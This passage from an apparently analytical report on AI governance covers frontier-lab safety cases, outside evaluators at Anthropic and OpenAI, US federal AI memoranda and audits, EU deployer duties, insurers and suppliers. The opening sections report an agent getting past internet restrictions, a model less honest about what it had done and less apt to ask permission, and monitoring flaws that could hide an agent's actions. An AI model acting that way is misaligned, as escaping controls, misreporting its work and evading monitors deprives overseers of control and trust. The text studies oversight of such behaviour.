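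In late September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again, because an agent had got past its internet restrictions. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model that was close to release. Mowshowitz's newsletter article *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks.

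Testing inside OpenAI stopped a product. Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented this as normal business, saying the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, the decision is little evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers wanted but its safety staff did not.

### Safety cases

After the second training pause, OpenAI proposed making a safety case before continuing its training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it, and noted that a safety case could inform internal deployment.

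To turn test results into a safety case, the developer has to state a claim, such as "this model will not cause serious harm while employees use it to write code", and explain why the evidence supports it. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three common arguments: that the model is unable to do the harm, that controls would stop it if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try.

The argument from inability is the easiest to test but gets weaker as models improve. The argument from control depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model that tries to leave its isolated environment succeeds once in 100 attempts, and the monitor misses one attempt in ten. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 1,000 gets past both safeguards. If the same trick defeats both, the figure is close to one in 100. A good safety case would have to show which figure is nearer the truth.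 The third argument requires evidence about how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test, which is hard to collect.

Anthropic had made a similar promise before OpenAI did. Its 2025 policy required an "affirmative case" for certain advanced models that identified the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's plan might not be enough but would be far better than existing practice if the company carried it out in full.

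By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. These measures provide useful evidence for a case about control. But a company that writes the case, chooses the evidence and approves the result has the same conflict of interest as the department that vouches for its own refund agent. An outsider needs to be able to read the case and reject it, or at least object in public.

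### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay because disclosing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but the delay needs a limit, or the company can use it to postpone bad news.

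The promises soon gained political backing. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

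Listed companies have long had all three for their financial accounts, so a board would find the accord familiar. OpenAI already had a board committee in 2025, so it needed no change there. Having an outside auditor was more demanding, because "auditor" could mean anything from a firm that checks whether staff follow a written policy to researchers who attack the safeguards.

A legislature can make such reviews harder to abandon. Illinois Senate Bill 315 deals with annual audits of AI developers. A yearly audit is well suited to checking whether a committee meets or staff follow the company's framework, but less suited to checking the safeguards around a training run. OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, and rebuilt much of its monitoring between the two pauses, so an auditor who visited in June would have examined monitoring that had largely been replaced by autumn.

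### What outside evaluators have received since October

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

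Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing the removed text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

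METR is the only evaluator with such access. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators can carry out narrow investigations but need Anthropic's permission to publish them. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A claim that "independent evaluators" have examined Anthropic could therefore refer to very different kinds of review.

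Outsiders had already worked inside OpenAI before the September promises. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has since repaired every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators have not checked the repairs. They also examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings do not show how well the monitoring added in August works.

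OpenAI announced its larger programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each firm's role. Apollo Research will study whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what people intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training and help to correct them.

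Goodfire's role differs from the others because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire may well do more to make the models safer than an auditor would. But an organisation that helps repair a model should not certify the repair, for the same reason a company should not hire its adviser as its auditor.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it selects the employees the team may interview. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement states these restrictions.

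| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | From October 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Four months, announced in November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six | Two | Six |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; it must hear of substantive talks with others |
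| Publication | Anthropic has no veto; METR can dispute removals in public | A broad summary; OpenAI could remove passages, and the evaluators could not disclose this | Apollo may explain its conditions and limits in public |

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

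The restrictions on interviews matter because staff can reveal risks that the company has not thought of, which an evaluator could miss by reading only the documents the company selects. An engineer might mention, for example, that a team switches off the monitor on busy days, but will probably keep quiet if OpenAI has to know about the conversation first. So far Anthropic has kept its promise more fully than OpenAI, although both companies still choose who evaluates them, and neither arrangement has run long enough to show whether a bad finding would stop a model.

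### Why the changes came together

From late July to the end of September, the companies responded to serious incidents, matched each other's promises and signed a political agreement. Each of these could explain why their arrangements look alike, but they happened so close together that it is hard to tell their effects apart by date.

A shared operating problem best explains the technical controls. OpenAI began to monitor whole sequences of actions after a model exploited gaps between individual actions, and it restricted internet access because isolation had failed. ITPro describes a wave of admissions of similar failures after the Hugging Face incident, so other developers had reason to look for the same remedies. However, Anthropic delayed the early training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI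 προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Imitation is more plausible for the promise to let in outside evaluators. Altman matched Amodei's commitment before either company had announced terms for it, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect organisations to do when nobody knows what works. But OpenAI had finished its pilot with METR and Redwood a month earlier, so Anthropic's example seems to have affected what OpenAI promised and when, more than whether it would let evaluators in.

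The companies made their promises 17 days before the accord, so it cannot have caused them unless the companies knew it was coming. It may have affected how they carried out those promises, since both companies cited it when they announced their evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's November announcement mentioned the accord but left out Altman's stronger pledge. Political pressure may therefore have made outside review more common while giving companies an easier standard to meet. ITPro writes that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but in the statement ITPro quotes, OpenAI says only that the assessments support its commitments under the accord.

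Some of the resemblance comes from METR. It has evaluators at both companies, and OpenAI credits it in its governance framework with first proposing the kind of safety policy that developers now publish. The same small organisation is likely to ask for similar access and look for similar faults wherever it works. Anthropic has also compared its arrangement with the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. That makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank cannot choose its inspectors.

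Competition gives developers another reason to deliberately adopt similar practices, because one that pauses alone may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI argued on 1 December that common standards would protect companies that take more precautions. It proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model passes a set capability level, but left open who would enforce this. It wants to base the levels partly on how well a model predicts text, though its chief scientist accepts that such scores are hard to compare between companies.

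Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. If they do, their controls will probably become more alike by agreement, whether or not the controls work. The terms they give evaluators will be better evidence of why the companies change their controls. If OpenAI drops its list of approved interviewees after a few assessments, it may have learned that the list hides problems, but if Anthropic adopts such a list, competition would be a likelier explanation.

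## How law, supervisors, insurers and customers shape the structures

The accord that AI developers signed in September 2026 is voluntary, but many organisations that use AI face firmer demands. A government can order its departments to appoint an officer, a supervisor can penalise a bank, and a large customer can switch to another supplier. If such pressure explains why organisations oversee AI in similar ways, oversight posts and forms should appear soon after someone demands them, be rarer where nobody does, and decline when the demand ends.

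American federal agencies are the best place to test this because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out the president's policies, has told them what to set up and by when.

### What the federal memoranda required

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) in March 2024, under President Biden. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced these instructions with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21).

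| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Every agency, within 60 days | Every agency, within 60 days |
| Governance board, at the 24 largest agencies | Within 60 days; the deputy secretary chairs it; meets at least twice a year | Within 90 days; the deputy secretary chairs it; no set number of meetings |
| Uses that need extra safeguards | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
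| Main safeguards | Impact assessment, testing, independent evaluation, monitoring, training, human oversight and public notice; for effects on rights, also bias checks, notice of adverse decisions, appeals and a way to opt out | Testing, impact assessment with independent review, monitoring, training, human oversight, appeals and user feedback |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

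Under the 2025 rules, a use is high-impact if the AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, health, or access to housing or credit. Before deploying such a system, the agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. A colleague who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. If the system doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it.

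An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing and may not delegate that power. Limited pilots are exempt from the safeguards only if the officer certifies them. Formally, this is more authority than most of the top AI roles had in the survey of 351 organisations. However, the officer need not be the person who accepts the risk. OMB wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to do that. It also says the chief AI officer will "champion" the agency's AI goals, so these officers, like many of their counterparts in business, have to both promote AI and police it.

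### What the agencies did

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that at least 57 agencies had chief AI officers by July 2024, about four months after the first memorandum. The German public bodies that Schmitz and colleagues studied had no comparable order and mostly relied on existing units. We would expect this contrast if the mandate created the posts, but the German study's six interviews are too few to prove much.

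Some agencies already had a chief AI officer before OMB's 2024 memorandum, which includes instructions for those agencies. Both memoranda let an agency give the title to an existing executive, such as its chief information officer, so the 57 officers may include people who already held other posts. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* traces the inventories further back, to a 2020 executive order.

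The US Department of Agriculture Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that the department had appointed its AI officer and published a compliance plan, an AI strategy and an inventory, but had not updated its internal policies, written a policy on generative AI or put the safeguards for high-impact uses in place. When inspectors asked how the department had classified eight uses that looked high-impact, they found that staff had either not done the reviews or not documented them.

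Outsiders could see everything the department had finished, because agencies must tell OMB who their chief AI officer is and post their plan, strategy and inventory online. Most of the unfinished work would have stayed hidden without an inspection. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan predicted, but two of the three missing items were documents, so the department hadn't simply done the paperwork and neglected the practice.

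The inspectors also found that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had started without an authorisation to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to accept a system's security risks. A departmental regulation had required this authorisation for IT systems since 2014, so the novelty of AI is a poor excuse. The inspector general blamed the department for putting AI deployment ahead of security and governance.

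In response, the department promised to introduce a checklist for all IT purchases by the end of June 2026. The checklist would confirm that any AI use was in the inventory and that somebody had assessed its impact. The chief AI officer or a delegate would then approve or refuse the submission. The department already had this officer because of the memorandum, but it promised the officer a veto over purchases only after an inspection.

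Other audits found similar gaps. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security had a chief AI officer and several working groups, yet its inspector general listed 20 areas for improvement. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 126 active uses in the tax agency's AI inventory and found AI tools for building criminal cases that the inventory left out. Several bodies oversaw individual uses, but none managed AI investments across the agency.

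Federal agencies responded in different ways to the deadline for high-impact uses. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and some did not reply. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs took four uses out of operation and filled in the compliance fields for the 90 it kept. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory as not high-impact, which removed the need for safeguards. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

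Reclassification can be correct, since an assistant that tidies up meeting notes may never have been high-impact. But it also takes less work than an impact assessment, so an agency short of time has a reason to prefer it. Hardly any agency used a waiver, perhaps because the officer has to justify each one to OMB. Official statements can also be more reassuring than the records. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and nobody had completed the independent review.

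### The effect of replacing the first memorandum

The change of memorandum in 2025 is only a partial test of whether structures survive without the rule that created them, because the new memorandum kept the officers, boards and inventories. But it dropped the duties to notify people of adverse decisions and to offer them a human alternative, and it gave agencies another 16 months to put the remaining safeguards in place.

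Some agencies seem to have had few of the required checks in place. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment as the 2026 deadline approached. The first memorandum generally required one for such uses by December 2024, although some of the nine may be newer than that, and agencies could ask for an extension of up to a year.

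The share of uses that agencies put in the riskiest category also appears to have fallen, though much of the drop may not be real. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives 12% for 2025, compared with roughly 16% under the old categories. However, a federal summary, *AI in Action*, put the 2024 figure at about 13%. NASA also increased its inventory from 18 uses to 425, mainly by adding research projects it had previously left out. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses, so the 2025 share would have been about 14% without NASA.

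Agencies' discretion probably accounts for some of the rest. OMB presumes that certain kinds of use are high-impact, but agencies decided that 110 such uses were not. If they had counted all 110 as high-impact, the share would have been about 15%. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies justified such decisions by arguing that the AI was not the "principal basis" for anything, a test she considers extremely narrow.

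Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, pointed out that the VA's 2025 inventory left out details about managing risks that the 2024 edition had included. She acknowledged that the VA may still be taking the same precautions without publishing them. The clearest loss after the change was therefore in disclosure, and it is hard to tell whether the precautions also weakened.

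### Supervisors in health and finance

The VA runs a large health system. Its Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) provides something close to a controlled comparison of two ways clinicians use AI to draft medical notes. One is Ambient AI Scribe, a tool on trial that listens to appointments. The other is pasting clinical information into a general chat tool, either VA GPT or Copilot Chat.

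The VA classified the scribe as high-impact, which required the VA to test the tool, assess its impact and monitor it. It did not classify the chat tools as high-impact, and they got none of these safeguards, although staff often used them for similar work. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes.

The VA made the classification itself, so the comparison is not an experiment. The scribe was also a single product with a medical purpose, which makes it easier to test than a chat tool. But VA leaders also compared the chat tools to search engines, an analogy the inspector general rejected because a search engine finds existing pages and a chat tool writes new text. One leader said the guidance was to minimise "unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight". That is a fair reading of part of the 2025 memorandum,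 which asks agencies both to remove barriers and to manage risks, so an outside demand can weaken a control as well as create one.

The VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found none that mentioned AI. This does not show that AI was safe, because the system had no category for AI and staff could not tell which records AI had helped to write. After the inspector general issued a preliminary warning in January 2026, the VA gave its patient safety centre a place on the subcommittee that assesses AI and began planning an AI category for the reports. The VA does not expect to finish its guidance on clinical use of the chat tools until April 2027.

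The Australian financial supervisor APRA found that access controls at the firms it reviewed had not caught up with AI agents. These firms were already closely supervised, so general duties to control risk had not been enough to produce that control. APRA now expects an inventory, which a bank can turn directly into a register and a list of named owners. The published accounts show what APRA asked for, but not what the firms did in response.

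Since April 2026, federal guidance has set no fixed timetable for American banks to revalidate their models. If banks cut back their yearly reviews, the old guidance was probably keeping those reviews going. Banks that continue may have found the reviews useful, or may not want to be the first to stop.

### The EU's duties on deployers

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on private companies as well as public bodies. Article 26 covers organisations that use high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. It would cover a tool that ranks applicants for jobs in the retailer's shops, but probably not the retailer's refund agent.

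| Duty under Article 26 | What the retailer would need for its recruitment tool |
|---|---|
| Give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | A trained recruiter who can overrule the ranking and has time to look at applications |
| Follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the supplier and authorities if it presents a serious risk | Regular checks, and someone with the power to switch the tool off |
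| Keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months | Storage for the logs, and a contract that gives the retailer access to them |
| Tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, and tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them | A notice to applicants, and a step in the launch plan for informing staff where the tool affects them |

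The article does not require a chief AI officer or a governance committee. A company may find a committee convenient for meeting these duties, but the law alone can't explain why it chose one, or why the committee also reviews uses that are not high-risk.

These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments that took effect in July 2026, days before the first deadline, moved that deadline to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, which gives the same new months, some of the Act's transparency requirements are already in force.

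Many companies had set up AI oversight long before the original deadline. Most organisations the IAPP surveyed in spring 2024, before the Act entered into force, were already working on AI governance. Some were probably preparing for the Act, whose outline had been public since 2021. But Europe did not rank first for any role in the survey of 351 organisations, which suggests that the Act was not the main cause. This evidence is limited because American firms that sell in Europe have to prepare for the Act too.

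The postponement allows a better test of whether firms were hiring to meet the deadline. A researcher could count European job advertisements for AI compliance staff before and after July 2026, separately for firms that use AI to screen applicants or score borrowers and for firms with no high-risk uses. If advertisements fell only in the first group, firms were hiring for the deadline. Similar falls in both groups would suggest another cause, such as tighter budgets. The count would have to start well before late 2025, when the European Commission proposed the delay, because firms could anticipate it from then on.

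### Insurers and customers

An insurer can influence a company's oversight by asking on the application form whether the company keeps a list of its AI systems or requires a person to approve payments. A false answer may let the insurer refuse a later claim, so whoever signs the form has a reason to check the answers. The insurer can also exclude losses caused by AI from the policy. The company must then bear those losses itself, which gives it a reason to be careful but no guidance on which checks to set up.

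In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Demand for cover also seems strong. A Mondaq article cites a survey of 600 companies by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, in which 90% said they would value insurance against AI risks and two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But these answers didn't commit the companies to buying cover, and the article says only that companies with good AI governance "may have an edge". It is hard to find a documented case of a company that set up a committee or approval step because its insurer insisted. Insurance could plausibly lead companies to adopt similar structures in future, but it is a poor explanation for the similarities that exist now.

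There is clearer evidence of customers' influence. According to David Baum, the payments company Brex built a tool to monitor its agents partly in response to demand from its large customers. But Baum sells agent governance software, and Brex also had its own reasons to monitor its agents.

Governments are unusually powerful customers, and their rules for public agencies could change how private companies work. The 2025 memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact AI even if they cannot see the supplier's code or training data, for example by giving the supplier test cases and examining the results. It also suggests contract terms that stop a supplier from using agency data to improve its commercial products without permission. A supplier that accepts such terms has to keep the government's data separate, and may find it easier to do the same for all its customers.

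Suppliers can resist customers' terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, proposed a standard AI clause. According to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, the draft did not mention suppliers' standard commercial terms, which these contracts typically include. After requests from industry, the agency extended the comment period and left the clause out of its next contract update. Smaller buyers have even less leverage, so a hospital that wants unusual terms from a large software company may have to accept the standard ones.

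### How organisations help to define compliance

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, argued that organisations also shape the law. Her main case was the civil rights legislation of the 1960s, which banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which lawyers and personnel managers recommended as protection against lawsuits. Once most large employers had these structures, judges began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that organisations partly determine the content of the laws that are supposed to govern them.

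Edelman and her colleagues tested the last step in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), a study of about 1,000 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over time to defer to employers' structures in this way. In her account, employers could change what the law meant in practice after Congress had passed it, without intending to. This differs from lobbying, which happens before a rule is final.

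AI rules are vague enough to allow the same process. Article 26 requires "competence" in the people who oversee a system but doesn't specify how many hours of training a recruiter needs. If most firms settle on a one-hour online course, a regulator may come to regard the course as normal and a firm without one as careless, whether or not it helps recruiters spot a bad ranking. In health care, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, wrote its 2025 guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The guidance's first element is a formal AI governance structure, which many large hospitals already had. A researcher who later saw hospitals following the guidance could easily conclude that the accreditor had caused a practice it had partly copied from them.

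The result of the federal "principal basis" test also depends on how an organisation describes its own work. The VA's inspectors used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, and said this was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. That claim is reasonable because they checked the output against the sources, but an agency that did no checking could say the same. Friedler proposed asking whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which would be harder to evade.

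Edelman's theory makes it hard to use timing or wording to test whether a law produced a structure. If companies and regulators use the same terms, either may have taken them from the other, and a structure that matches a law exactly may be one that lawmakers had already seen in large firms. The federal chief AI officer is a mild example, since some agencies had the post before OMB required all agencies to have one.

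Inspectors sometimes check more than whether an organisation has an AI officer and a strategy. At the Agriculture Department, they also asked for the records on eight particular uses of AI. But the inspector general will close the related recommendation once the department provides a copy of its new checklist and is using it. The department won't have to show that its chief AI officer has ever refused a purchase. The VA's inspector general has promised to check whether the changes there have worked and lasted, which is harder to satisfy with a document.

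## Imitation, professions, suppliers and shared problems as causes of similarity

No law requires the retailer to set up a committee or a registry for its refund agent. It might still do so because a well-known company has one, its privacy manager learned about them on a course, its software came with one, or it has more proposals than its staff can read. An outsider who saw only the resulting committee or registry could not tell why the retailer had set it up.

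### Copying a well-known firm

DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to copy each other when nobody knows what works, and AI oversight fits that description. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* found no clear best practice for organising an AI governance team. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report Infographic 2025* promoted the report as a way to learn "how your peers are implementing AI governance". The report profiles seven companies, including Mastercard, IBM and the consultancy BCG, so a manager setting up a committee can read how a well-known firm runs one.

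Nobody seems to have traced the spread of AI committees from one of these firms to a later adopter. The spread of model cards is easier to trace. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in 2018 as a short document that explains what a trained model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Google, OpenAI and other developers then published cards for their own models. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a bank that now writes a model card for a statistical model that selects which customers get a higher credit limit.

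The bank has adapted the contents to its own work. Its card covers whether the training data are complete, recent and balanced, how the model treats customers close to the approval threshold, and whether it disadvantages particular groups. Before the model goes live, an independent model-risk unit reviews the card and internal audit checks that staff followed the steps. Bank supervisors expected such documentation long before 2018, so the bank seems to have borrowed a name and format from AI developers for a job it already had to do.

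The order in which AI developers published their safety policies fits imitation well, but it could also reflect political pressure. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to what its models could do, an idea METR had helped to develop. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and by 2025 Stelling and colleagues had twelve such policies to score. Companies adopted the idea more readily than the demanding details, since the median policy scored about half as much as Anthropic's. The British government also asked leading developers to publish such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish theirs.

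A structure that appears before the problem it is meant to solve would be a better sign of copying. In the IAPP survey, 30% of organisations that did not yet use AI were already working on AI governance. They could hardly have been responding to failures of their own AI systems. Some may have been copying their peers, but others were probably sensibly preparing to buy AI.

Looking at other firms doesn't always lead to copying. BCG compared the risk management tools on the market, concluded that none met its needs, and built its own.

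### What professionals bring with them

Privacy managers in different industries study the same syllabus for the IAPP's certificate in AI governance, and the IAPP sells a textbook to go with it. Heather Domin, who holds the certificate and leads responsible AI at the IT services firm HCLTech, says in the IAPP's report that the certificate helps job candidates stand out. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, offers credentials in AI audit and AI security management to people who already have a qualification in their field. These people are likely to apply methods they already know, such as sampling records and testing controls.

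Both associations gain members and fees if organisations decide they need certified staff. ISACA (2026) polled 681 professionals in Europe and argued that better procedures would not be enough without people with the expertise to evaluate AI risk. That may be true, but ISACA trains and certifies such people.

Many of those who now oversee AI come from privacy. IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024) found that 80% of privacy functions had taken on duties beyond privacy. At Mastercard, the privacy and data teams, which had worked together on complying with European privacy law, formed a central AI governance programme in 2022. The chief privacy officer co-chairs the council that reviews potentially high-risk uses. At TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, the office responsible for data and trust wrote the policies on generative AI, using principles it already had.

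Mastercard and TELUS both use written assessments of AI systems, much like the assessments that privacy staff already carried out. A shared background in privacy seems to have given them this similar first step, but they otherwise divide the work differently. Mastercard relies on a core team of specialists and a council of senior leaders. TELUS gives special training to a "data steward" in each area of the business, and any employee can join the group that attacks new systems to find their weaknesses.

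Frameworks can spread a design among people who never meet. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems and document who is responsible for them. An organisation that follows it will have a registry and named owners. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a guide for organisations outside the EU that draws on evidence from four African countries, recommends a preliminary risk category for every system and a named business owner for each important one. Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not mention business owners, so a company that follows the guide adopts common professional practice along with the law.

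However, few development teams seem to have studied the NIST framework. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), 30% of respondents said their teams had received education on it, and this was the most common answer. Small companies reported about 14% familiarity with most major standards. The survey's sponsor, Pacific AI, recruited some respondents through its own newsletter, so familiarity may be lower elsewhere. The framework could still reach other organisations through an auditor or consultant who knows it.

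If professional training shapes oversight, what employers look for should depend less on the law. KRDO's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026) cites a study of hiring in Europe in which fewer than three in ten advertisements for AI governance jobs named the EU AI Act. This is weak evidence, because the article reads like a supplier's marketing and an employer can want help with the Act without naming it. A proper test would record who designed each organisation's oversight and what they had trained as. The questionnaire behind *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* covered whom the top AI role reported to, but not what its holder had done before.

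### Structures that come with the software

Suppose the retailer and a bank both build their agents with Microsoft's tools. Microsoft says Agent 365, its product for managing agents, gives each agent its own identity and lists it on a central administration page. When an employee asks to publish an agent to the whole organisation, an administrator sees its description, owner, data and tools. The administrator then rejects the agent or publishes it to everyone or to chosen groups.

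After publication, the administrator can block the agent, delete it or give it a new owner, and Microsoft offers these same actions to every customer. An employee who changes the agent must submit it again for another review, according to Microsoft's *Submit agent to the Agent Store from Agent Builder*. A default template applies a standard set of security and data controls. The retailer and the bank would therefore have the same registry, record of owners and approval step, although neither had designed them or heard of the other's.

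Suppliers introduce some of these structures without being asked. Microsoft (2026) announced that from July customers would get a new procedure for requesting and approving Microsoft-built agents, which would switch on automatically and need no setup.

Controls that look the same may differ in strictness. By default, Microsoft lets all users in an organisation access agents, subject to its existing policies. A Microsoft training page also warns that agents can reach users without an administrator seeing them if publishing approval isn't enabled, although the page on requests presents approval as a requirement. One customer may therefore review every agent while another with the same screens reviews few. The software also doesn't specify what evidence an administrator should ask for. The request gives the agent's owner and data sources, but the retailer would also want to know how the agent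 did on 1,000 old refund cases.

Microsoft's documentation describes what customers receive but not how many of them use it. Customers may also influence suppliers, who tend to build tools around what their largest customers already do. Even so, default settings are a good explanation for why registries and approval screens look alike in unrelated industries, though not for why committees do, because software does not set up committees.

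Other suppliers offer similar products. IBM advertises its place in the research firm Gartner's first ranking of AI governance platforms. Such rankings give suppliers a reason to match each other's features. ViClinic, a health technology company, used IBM's products to build a system of AI agents in which clinicians approve the important outputs. A hospital that buys the system also gets the approval step.

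Suppliers and consultancies also publish surveys about the structures they sell. Dayaratna (2026), in *The Chief AI Officer*, writes that companies need a single executive accountable for AI and describes a move towards central control of agents. Microsoft sponsored the publication, which ends with an advertisement for a Microsoft product for building and governing agents. Zapier sells software that lets employees automate their own work. Its report, *The Ultimate Enterprise AI Governance Report*, is based on a survey of 200 technical leaders and practitioners and lists central approval boards among the things holding AI back.

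Recruiters and accounting firms also publish surveys on subjects related to the services they sell. Heidrick & Struggles, which recruits AI leaders, covers how companies organise and pay them in its *2025 Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Analytics Officers Artificial Intelligence Report* (2026). Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory firm that sells advice on AI governance, surveyed nearly 1,000 business leaders. Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* (2026) reports that 46% of them named governance or compliance barriers as a cause of disappointing AI results, more than named any other cause. The firms' commercial interests do not make the figures wrong, and nobody has measured whether readers act on them. These sellers agree that customers need more or better AI governance but recommend different kinds, so their surveys are more likely to spread the general idea than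 one particular structure.

### Whether AI tools spread average practices

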